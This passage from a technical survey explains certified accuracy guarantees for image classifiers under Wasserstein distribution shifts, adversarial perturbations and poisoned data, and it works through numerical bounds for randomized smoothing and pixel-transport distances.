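| Hue | Angle of rotation | Random rotation | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | Sum of the two settings | Even spread from 0 to a | ε/a |
| Any change to pixels | Euclidean distance between images | Gaussian noise on pixels | erf(ε/(2√2σ)) |

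The same radius means something different in each row, so one can't compare radii between rows. For the first four balls, a blur, or a colour cast on only half of the image, has infinite cost, so the certificate doesn't cover it at any radius. Kumar and colleagues leave shifts such as weather and facial expressions to future work because they lack a suitable distance function.

For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of the same average size. This is good evidence that the bounds are useful, since random shifts are easier to withstand than worst-case shifts.

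### Adversarial changes and poisoned data

For deliberate attacks, Kumar and colleagues return to the Euclidean ground cost and add Gaussian noise to the pixels. Pairing each image with its altered version is one possible transport plan, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the average size of the attack's changes. Their attacker alters an image only if a change smaller than a chosen threshold can fool the network.

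On CIFAR-10, the noisy classifier's certified accuracy was far above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack, but an adversarially trained network would have been a harder test. The certificate also weakens quickly. At a noise level of 0.5 and an average change of 0.5, even a classifier with no errors on noisy images could be certified as only 62% accurate.

The theorem limits the difference in both directions, so one can also use results on the altered distribution to draw conclusions about the original. Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners alter the images so that a network trained on them does well on similarly altered images but badly on ordinary ones. If the alterations are small and random noise is added to the network's inputs, its accuracy on the two kinds of image must be similar. With noise of 0.4 and changes of at most 0.1, 70% accuracy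 on altered images guarantees at least about 60% on ordinary ones.

The proof requires the altered images to be independent samples. But the original poisoning method alters all the images together, so Kumar and colleagues used a fixed network to alter each one separately. The defence kept the two accuracies close even for large alterations, but substantially reduced both.

### Concave bounds without noise

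*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) applies the same argument about averages to a network without noise. For each distance t, it finds the largest increase in loss that moving any one image in a sample by at most t can cause. The certificate is the lowest concave curve that never falls below these increases. At order 1, the curve's height at ε bounds the increase in average loss. The function ψ of Kumar and colleagues is a curve of this kind, but it follows from the noise and requires no search.

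For classification error, the largest increase jumps from 0 to 1 at the smallest distance from a correctly classified image to an error. The lowest concave curve above it is a straight line up to that distance, so the single most fragile image sets the line's slope and can make the certificate useless at larger radii. In the earlier example with five images, this distance was 0.2. The certificate is exact at a radius of 0.03, but at 0.1 it gives 50% when the true figure is 32%, and at 0.3 it gives 100% when the true figure is 56%.

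Chu also derives a lower bound by averaging over the images instead of taking the largest increase. In the example, this bound is 42.5% at a radius of 0.3. The classifier passes if the upper bound is below an acceptable error rate and fails if the lower bound is above it. If the acceptable rate lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive.

Finding these distances exactly is impractical for a large network, so Chu builds concave bounds layer by layer, including for attention layers. These bounds can be tighter than a Lipschitz bound, which assumes that the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate. Estimates based on the gradient at the original images, as in the Wasserstein gradient attack, are accurate only for very small radii and are not true upper bounds. Chu tests the layer-by-layer bounds on a regression task, so they have not yet produced a certified accuracy for an image classifier.

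### The sample and the population

A distribution ball can be centered on a finite sample, such as 10,000 test images, or on the population from which the sample came. A certificate for the first ball covers altered versions of those images. A certificate for the second also covers new images, but it has to allow for statistical error because nobody knows the population exactly.

Sinha and colleagues prove a population certificate by adding an error term to their bound for the training sample. The term shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows with the network's complexity. They acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots. They also give a version centered on the test set, which doesn't need the term.

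Most of the error term comes from certifying with the same images that trained the network. If one fixes the network and the penalty before drawing 10,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller term. For a loss between 0 and M, adding 0.019M to the certificate is enough for 99.9% confidence.

For their certificate, Kumar and colleagues need only a confidence bound on accuracy under the original distribution. But CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so their 100,000 samples must include more than one random version of some images. These samples give a precise estimate of accuracy on the dataset, but a less precise estimate of accuracy on new images than 100,000 independent images would. At 87.9% accuracy and 99.9% confidence, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points for 100,000 independent images and 1 point for 10,000.

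Another approach is to make the ball around the sample large enough to contain the population, but this works badly for images. According to Chu, the required radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N examples with n dimensions, so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many examples. Even if CIFAR-10 images vary in only 26 independent ways, as some estimates suggest, halving the radius would take about 67 million times as many images.

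Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a second uncertainty set for the statistical error. With Pₙ for the sample, their set contains every distribution Q for which some intermediate distribution R satisfies

$$W_p(P_n,R)\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(R,Q)\le\gamma$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and γ is now its limit. In practice, the adversary alters the images, then gives more weight to the harder ones. With γ = 0.1, it can give the harder half of the images 71% of the total weight.

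Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss over this set bounds the population loss with high probability. For the probability to be meaningful, γ must exceed

$$\frac{m\,\ln(4/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is now the sample size and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible images. The radius δ depends on ε and on how far apart two images can be. They argue that m is manageable because real images vary in relatively few independent ways.

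With the paper's settings of 50,000 training images, γ = 0.1, order 1 and ε = 8/255 for the largest pixel change, δ is at most about 0.016. The condition then requires a set of about 900 reference images such that every possible image is within 0.016 of one of them at every pixel. CIFAR-10 images are far too varied for that, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the trained networks.

The training method may still be useful. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines. The table shows results, in percent, for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 under ordinary attacks that limit the change to each image.

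| Training method | No attack | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Wasserstein training | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| Wasserstein training with the second set | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 |

The second set roughly halves the decline, but stopping either of the other methods at its best point gives higher accuracy under attack.

### A fixed limit per image and an average error rate

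*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) bounds how often a system approves a prediction that an attack has changed. This guarantee falls between certifying a single prediction and certifying average accuracy. Every image has the same limit on how far an attack can move it, but the guarantee allows a small share of errors over the population.

This method replaces a slow certificate with a fast test, such as whether the network's confidence is above a threshold. It runs the slow certificate on a small set of unlabelled images and uses the results to choose the threshold. It then uses noise to extend the guarantee to attacked images. With Gaussian noise of 0.5, an error rate of 2.7% on unattacked images can rise to at most 5% when every image moves by up to 0.14.

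The same formula improves on the theorem of Kumar and colleagues when every image has the same limit. If accuracy on noisy images is p, then after moves of at most ε it is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 90% accuracy, noise of 0.5 and moves of at most 0.1, this guarantees 86%, compared with 82% from the more general theorem. The improvement does not apply to an order-1 ball, where some images can move much farther than others.

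Zargarbashi and colleagues compared their method with standard randomized smoothing on ImageNet, limiting the Euclidean change to 0.14 and allowing an error rate of 5%. Smoothing certified 70.1% of images and took 2,000 passes through the network for each. The faster test accepted 56.1% with 51 passes each, and its measured error rate was 2.29%. Running the full certificate whenever the faster test rejected an image raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes.

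The 5% limit is a share of all images, including those the test doesn't approve. If the test approves 56% of images, up to about 9% of those approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The error rate could also be much higher for one class than for another. As with certificates for one image, an unchanged prediction may be wrong.

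## What one guarantee implies about the other

Certificates for the image ball measure a change to an image by transport between pixels, while most distributional guarantees measure it by differences in pixel values. The two can be compared once they use the same ground cost, which also makes it possible to nest one transport problem inside the other.

### Image distance as the ground cost

Let w(x, x′) be the order-1 image Wasserstein distance between two images with the same total brightness. Using it as the ground cost between labelled images gives

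$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}w(x,x') & \text{if } y=y'\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'\end{cases}$$

A distribution ball with this ground cost involves two kinds of transport plan. For each pair of images, an inner plan turns one into the other by moving brightness between pixels. The outer plan moves probability between images, and the inner plan's cost is the cost per unit of probability moved. The outer Wasserstein distance has its own order, which determines how the adversary may divide the budget among images.

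At infinite order, no image may move by more than the radius, so the adversary is the pixel-transport attacker applied to each image separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves the general form of this equivalence for ground costs that come from a norm. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves a version for a much wider class of distances. It shows that the highest probability any distribution in the ball can give a set of images equals the probability, under the original distribution, that an image lies within the radius of that set. The adversary can reach this maximum by moving each image whole to a single destination.

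If each test image can move anywhere within its image ball, the worst-case error is the share of test images whose ball contains a misclassified image. Robust accuracy under pixel transport is therefore also worst-case accuracy under distribution shift, where the shift is bounded in infinite-order Wasserstein distance and the ground cost is, unusually, the pixel-transport distance between images.

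At a finite order, the attacker has an average transport budget. With 1,000 equally likely digits and a radius of 0.1, the options are:

- At infinite order, the attacker can move a tenth of every digit's brightness by one pixel, but cannot shift any digit as a whole.
- At order 2, the attacker can shift 10 whole digits by one pixel and leave the others alone.
- At order 1, the attacker can shift 100 whole digits by one pixel, or 10 digits by ten pixels.

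A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around a single image excludes the one-pixel shift that motivated the image ball, but a distributional budget of 0.1 allows that shift for some images because it limits only the average across images. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) accordingly describes the usual kind of Wasserstein distributional robustness as stronger than robustness to attacks with a fixed limit per image.

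Computing the nested distance between two datasets exactly requires an image distance for every pair of images with the same label. At order 1, the distance between the datasets' average images is a lower bound that is easier to compute. The bound holds because averaging the inner plans, weighted by the outer plan, gives a valid plan between the average images. If a new camera shifts every picture by one pixel, the average images are one pixel apart and the bound is exact. But the bound can also be zero for very different datasets. For example, if half of the images have a dot on the left and half have it on the right, replacing them all with images of two half-bright dots leaves the average unchanged.

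### From single images to average accuracy

Ho-Nguyen and Wright allow a general ground cost in their allocation problem, so the image distance can serve as that cost. The problem needs each image's distance to misclassification, which is usually unknown, but a certified radius for the correct label is a lower bound on it. Using certified radii instead never underestimates how easy an image is to misclassify, so it gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case error. Images without a certificate for the correct label get a radius of 0.

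In an example with five equally weighted images, the certified radii are 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, and the average budget is 0.002. The first image counts as an error without using any of the budget. Moving the second uses 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The remaining 0.001 is enough to move half of the third image's weight, because moving all of it would use 0.002. The worst-case error is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the certificates guarantee at least 50% accuracy.

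If 0.002 is instead the limit for each image, only the first can fail, so the guarantee is 80%. At order 2, the budget is 0.002², which is enough to move 0.16 of the second image's weight, so the guarantee is 64%. All three guarantees come from the same five certificates.

Papers rarely publish every radius, but even one point on a certified accuracy curve gives a bound. If a share s of the images has a certified radius of at least r, then at order p

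$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ s-\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\Big)^p$$

because the budget can move at most a share (ε/r)ᵖ of the weight that far. The best median radius that Levine and Feizi certified on MNIST was 0.0132, so s is one half. For an average budget of 0.001, this guarantees only 42% accuracy. The bound assumes that every image below the median has no protection at all, so the full list of radii would probably give a much better figure.

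The list would also need a higher confidence level than 95% per image. Certifying each image at 99.9995% is enough to give 95% confidence in 10,000 certificates together. With noise of 0.01 and 10,000 noisy copies, this lowers the radius for a unanimous vote from 0.020 to 0.017 under the original formula, a fairly small reduction.

Attacks can supply the opposite bound. The second stage of the attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* allocates weight among candidate images, and its linear program works just as well with image distances as with pixel-value distances. The candidates could come from dual projection or Frank-Wolfe. Bisection also carries over, because an even mixture of an original and an altered image is half as far from the original as the altered image is, in order-1 distance. The resulting accuracy would be an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the certified radii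 would give a lower bound for the same classifier.

### From average accuracy to single images

A distributional guarantee with the same ground cost limits how many images an attacker can break. If the worst-case error at order 1 and radius ε is at most ρ, then by Ho-Nguyen and Wright's result on conditional value-at-risk, the most fragile share ρ of the images has an average distance to misclassification of at least ε/ρ. An attacker limited to a distance below ε/ρ per image can therefore break at most a share ρ of the images.

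For example, a guarantee of at most 10% error for an average budget of 0.001 implies that at most 10% of the images can fail under a fixed per-image limit just below 0.01, nearly ten times the average budget. If more than 10% could fail under that limit, the adversary could concentrate the budget on those images and push the error above 10%.

The guarantee does not identify which images are fragile. Swapping the distances of two equally weighted images leaves the worst-case error unchanged, so which image has which distance cannot be worked out from that error alone. A hospital with a guarantee of 90% accuracy over its scans would still not know whether a particular patient's scan is fragile.

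The one exception is when the guaranteed error is smaller than the weight of a single image. With five images, a guarantee of at most 10% error at an order-1 radius of 0.002 means that every image is at least 0.02 from misclassification. If any image were closer, the adversary could turn more than 10% of the total weight into errors. For a test set of 10,000 images, the guaranteed error would have to be below 0.01%, far lower than in any of the published certificates described above.

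### Converting between ground costs

When the ground costs differ, one has to convert the radius first. For two images of total mass 1, the L1 change is the sum of the absolute changes in the pixels' shares of that mass. Half of this sum is the total variation distance, as *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* defines it, and also the least mass that has to leave its pixel to turn one image into the other.

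That mass travels at least one pixel. A plan that leaves all other mass in place never moves any of it farther than the grid's diameter D. Therefore

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-x'\rVert_1\ \le\ w(x,x')\ \le\ \tfrac{D}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert_1$$

*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves both inequalities for any finite set of places, using the smallest distance between two places for the lower bound. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) also gives the upper bound and notes that no such comparison holds in general when distances are unbounded.

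Both inequalities can hold with equality. In Levine and Feizi's example for the first, half of a single bright pixel's mass moves to its neighbour, giving an L1 change of 1 and an image distance of 0.5. For the second, moving all the mass from one corner of a 28-by-28 grid to the opposite corner gives an L1 change of 2 and an image distance of 38.2, the grid's diameter.

A guarantee for all L1 changes up to 0.2 thus covers image distances up to 0.1. Conversely, a guarantee for image distances up to 0.1 covers L1 changes only up to about 0.0052 on an MNIST digit, and only if the total brightness stays the same. These conversions work for single images and for distribution balls of the same order.

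Certificates for pixel values usually limit the Euclidean change or the largest change instead. At image distance w, the total mass that pixels lose is at most w, and so is the total mass that pixels gain. No pixel's share therefore changes by more than w, and the Euclidean change is at most √2 w. In ordinary pixel values, both limits are multiplied by the image's total brightness M. The table shows the image distance that a pixel-value certificate covers.

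| Certificate in pixel values | Image distance covered | Digit with M = 100 | CIFAR-10 image with M = 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes up to 1 | 1/(2M) | 0.0050 | 0.00033 |
| Euclidean change up to 0.5 | 0.5/(√2 M) | 0.0035 | 0.00023 |
| Largest change up to 8/255 | (8/255)/M | 0.00031 | 0.00002 |

A Euclidean certificate of 0.5 on this CIFAR-10 image covers about the same image distance as Levine and Feizi's best certified median on CIFAR-10, 0.000223. Applying the sharper formula to the same votes raises that median to about 0.00038, so noise designed for transport may still have an advantage. A fair test would have to compare that noise with both converted Euclidean certificates and Laplace noise on pixels.

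Converting a distributional guarantee requires more care because brightness varies between images. A safe conversion uses the brightest possible image. For CIFAR-10, that image has a total brightness of 3,072, and using it halves the figures in the last column.

### Why equal radii differ in strength

These inequalities allow a wide range, and real changes can fall anywhere within it. In a CIFAR-10 image where every value is 0.5, darkening the left half by 8/255 and brightening the right half by 8/255 stays within the standard limit on pixel changes, but moves about 3% of the mass by 16 pixels on average, for an image distance of 0.50. Moving the whole value of one pixel in one channel to its neighbour changes two values by 0.5, about 16 times the standard limit, but the image distance is only 0.00033.

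An image ball of radius 0.001 around this image therefore allows the second change but not the first, while the standard norm ball allows only the first. A guarantee for either ball does not cover the change that ball excludes.

Even for one type of change, the Euclidean distance and the image distance don't grow in proportion. Four times as much pixel noise quadruples the Euclidean distance but only doubles the order-2 image distance. In a case study of cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules, Lager and colleagues found that the image distance captured the structure of the dataset at noise levels where the Euclidean distance failed.

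Even with the ground cost fixed, the outer order still matters, as the much lower accuracies under order-1 attacks on pixel values showed.

### A flow-noise certificate for average accuracy

Inserting certified radii into the allocation problem requires thousands of noisy copies of every image. Combining Levine and Feizi's noise with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a more direct certificate for the nested ball. This bound follows from the two papers, but neither states it, and it appears to be unpublished even though Levine and Feizi co-wrote both.

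Flows between neighbouring pixels meet the theorem's condition on transformations, because applying one set of flows after another is the same as applying their sum. The theorem's distance between two images is then the smallest total flow that turns one into the other. This equals the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the images, with the distance between pixels measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

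The missing piece is the function ψ, which bounds the total variation between the noisy versions of two images. Kumar and colleagues derive it for Gaussian and uniform noise, but not for the Laplace noise that Levine and Feizi use. Let b be the scale of the Laplace noise, so that its density at t is proportional to e to the power −|t|/b. The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose the two images differ by a flow a across a single border. The two noise densities are equal halfway between their centers, and the overlap between them is e to the power −a/(2b). Their total variation is therefore 1 − exp(−a/(2b)).
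2. If the images differ across many borders, one can use the coupling form of total variation, which is the smallest probability with which two random draws can differ. For each border, one pairs the draws so that they agree as often as possible, independently of the other borders. The probability that they agree everywhere is the product of the overlaps. If the flows add up to r, this product is exp(−r/(2b)).
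3. The total variation is therefore at most

$$\psi(r)=1-e^{-r/(2b)}$$

This function is concave and never decreases, so the theorem applies. Average accuracy falls by at most 1 − exp(−r/(2b)) for every distribution within an order-1 nested distance r of the original.

Levine and Feizi report the standard deviation σ of their noise, and b is σ/√2. For σ = 0.01, b is about 0.00707. At a radius of 0.001, the largest drop is

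$$1-e^{-0.001/0.01414}\approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 percentage points. This radius counts steps. To cover a straight-line radius of 0.001, one uses a step radius √2 times as large, and the largest drop becomes 9.5 points. In general, the bound for a straight-line radius ε simplifies to 1 − exp(−ε/σ).

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) provides a check by bounding how far the success probability for one input can fall under Laplace noise, given its starting value. The largest fall its formula allows is also 1 − exp(−r/(2b)). With the numbers above, this is a fall from 53.4% to 46.6%.

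Levine and Feizi measured how often their MNIST networks classified a single noisy copy correctly. The guarantees in the table, in percent, are those accuracies minus the largest drop, with no allowance for sampling error.

| Noise σ | No shift | Straight-line radius 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 34.7 |
| 0.01 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 55.6 |
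| 0.02 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 |

The best noise level depends on the radius. A noise level of 0.01 gives the best guarantee at the first three radii, and 0.02 is slightly better at a radius of 0.005.

If every image has the same limit, the guarantee is much stronger. The noise density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(r/b), so the error rate can grow by at most that factor. With σ = 0.01 and a straight-line limit of 0.001, the factor is 1.22. The error rate rises from 5.05% to at most 6.2%, which guarantees 93.8% accuracy. The earlier guarantee of 85.4% is lower because it lets the attacker move some images much farther than others.

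Uniform noise may be a better choice than Laplace noise for an average budget. If each flow is uniform on an interval of width a, Kumar and colleagues' bound is r/a. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a width of about 0.035. At a straight-line radius of 0.001, the bound limits the drop to 4.1 points, compared with 9.5 for Laplace noise. This would help only if a network could classify images with uniform flow noise about as well as with Laplace noise. That seems plausible because Levine and Feizi's argument about noise in patches depends only on the variance, but it needs to be tested.

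### A vote and a single draw are different predictors

The combined certificate covers a system that draws one noisy copy of each image and returns the network's answer for that copy. Levine and Feizi's pointwise guarantee covers the most common answer over many copies. If the network is right on 60% of an image's noisy copies, a vote over all of them always gives the correct label, but a single draw is wrong 40% of the time. The single-draw system also has no stable label to certify unless the network gives every possible copy the same label.

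*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a radius for the vote that matches the sharper formula for flow noise after conversion to straight-line distance. If 99% of the noisy copies get the correct label and σ is 0.01, that radius is 0.0196.

One could instead derive a radius from total variation alone. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) shows that the leading label stays ahead if its lead is more than twice the total variation. In the same example, this gives a radius of only 0.0067. Total variation works well for average accuracy, but using it to protect one label ignores much of what is known about Laplace noise.

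Which predictor has the better guarantee under an average budget depends on how decisive the votes are. Take σ = 0.01 and an order-1 straight-line budget of 0.001:

| Share of copies classified correctly, for every image | Guaranteed accuracy of an ideal vote, % | Guaranteed accuracy of a single draw, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94.9 | 89.5 |
| 0.60 | 10.4 | 50.5 |

The figures for the vote come from inserting its certified radii into the allocation problem. With a share of 0.60, each radius is about 0.0011, so the attacker's budget is enough to push nearly every image past its radius. The single draw starts with many more errors but loses accuracy gradually.

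A guarantee for the single draw also implies a weaker one for the vote. An ideal vote can fail only on images where at least half of the single draws fail, so its error rate is at most twice that of a single draw. The 85.4% guarantee in the earlier table therefore implies at least 70.9% accuracy for the vote under the same shifts.

### Questions that identify the threat model

Words such as "Wasserstein ball", "Sinkhorn" and "distributional" do not settle which model a paper uses. These questions usually do:

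1. **What are the rows and columns of the cost matrix?** If they are pixels, as in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, the paper usually concerns the image ball. If they are labelled images, it concerns a distribution ball, and an infinite cost for changing labels is a clear sign of one.
2. **Is the worst case inside or outside the average over the data?** If the attacker chooses an altered version of each image before the averaging, every image has its own limit. If the attacker chooses a whole distribution, the images may share a budget. At infinite order, the two formulas have the same value, so only the ground cost distinguishes pixel transport from a limit on pixel values.
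3. **How does the paper measure the distance between two images?** It may use pixel values, the setting of a transformation such as a colour shift, or image distance. Only with image distance do certificates for the image ball apply without conversion.
4. **What are the order and unit of the radius?** A radius may limit each image or an average. It may count steps or straight-line distance, and may or may not include a final root. The symbol is no guide. In Wang's experiments, ε is a setting of the training method, while Δ is the size of the attack.
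5. **Which predictor does the guarantee cover, and what does it promise?** It may cover the network itself, a vote over noisy copies or a single random draw. It may promise an unchanged label for one image, or a minimum accuracy over many.
6. **Which changes did the test attack make?** Wang trained networks against shifts in the data distribution, with changes limited to 4% of the average Euclidean size of an image. The test was a projected gradient attack with a Euclidean limit. On MNIST, the method beat the baseline at every attack size, but the result depended heavily on ε. This is evidence of robustness to Euclidean changes in pixel values, and doesn't test transport between pixels.
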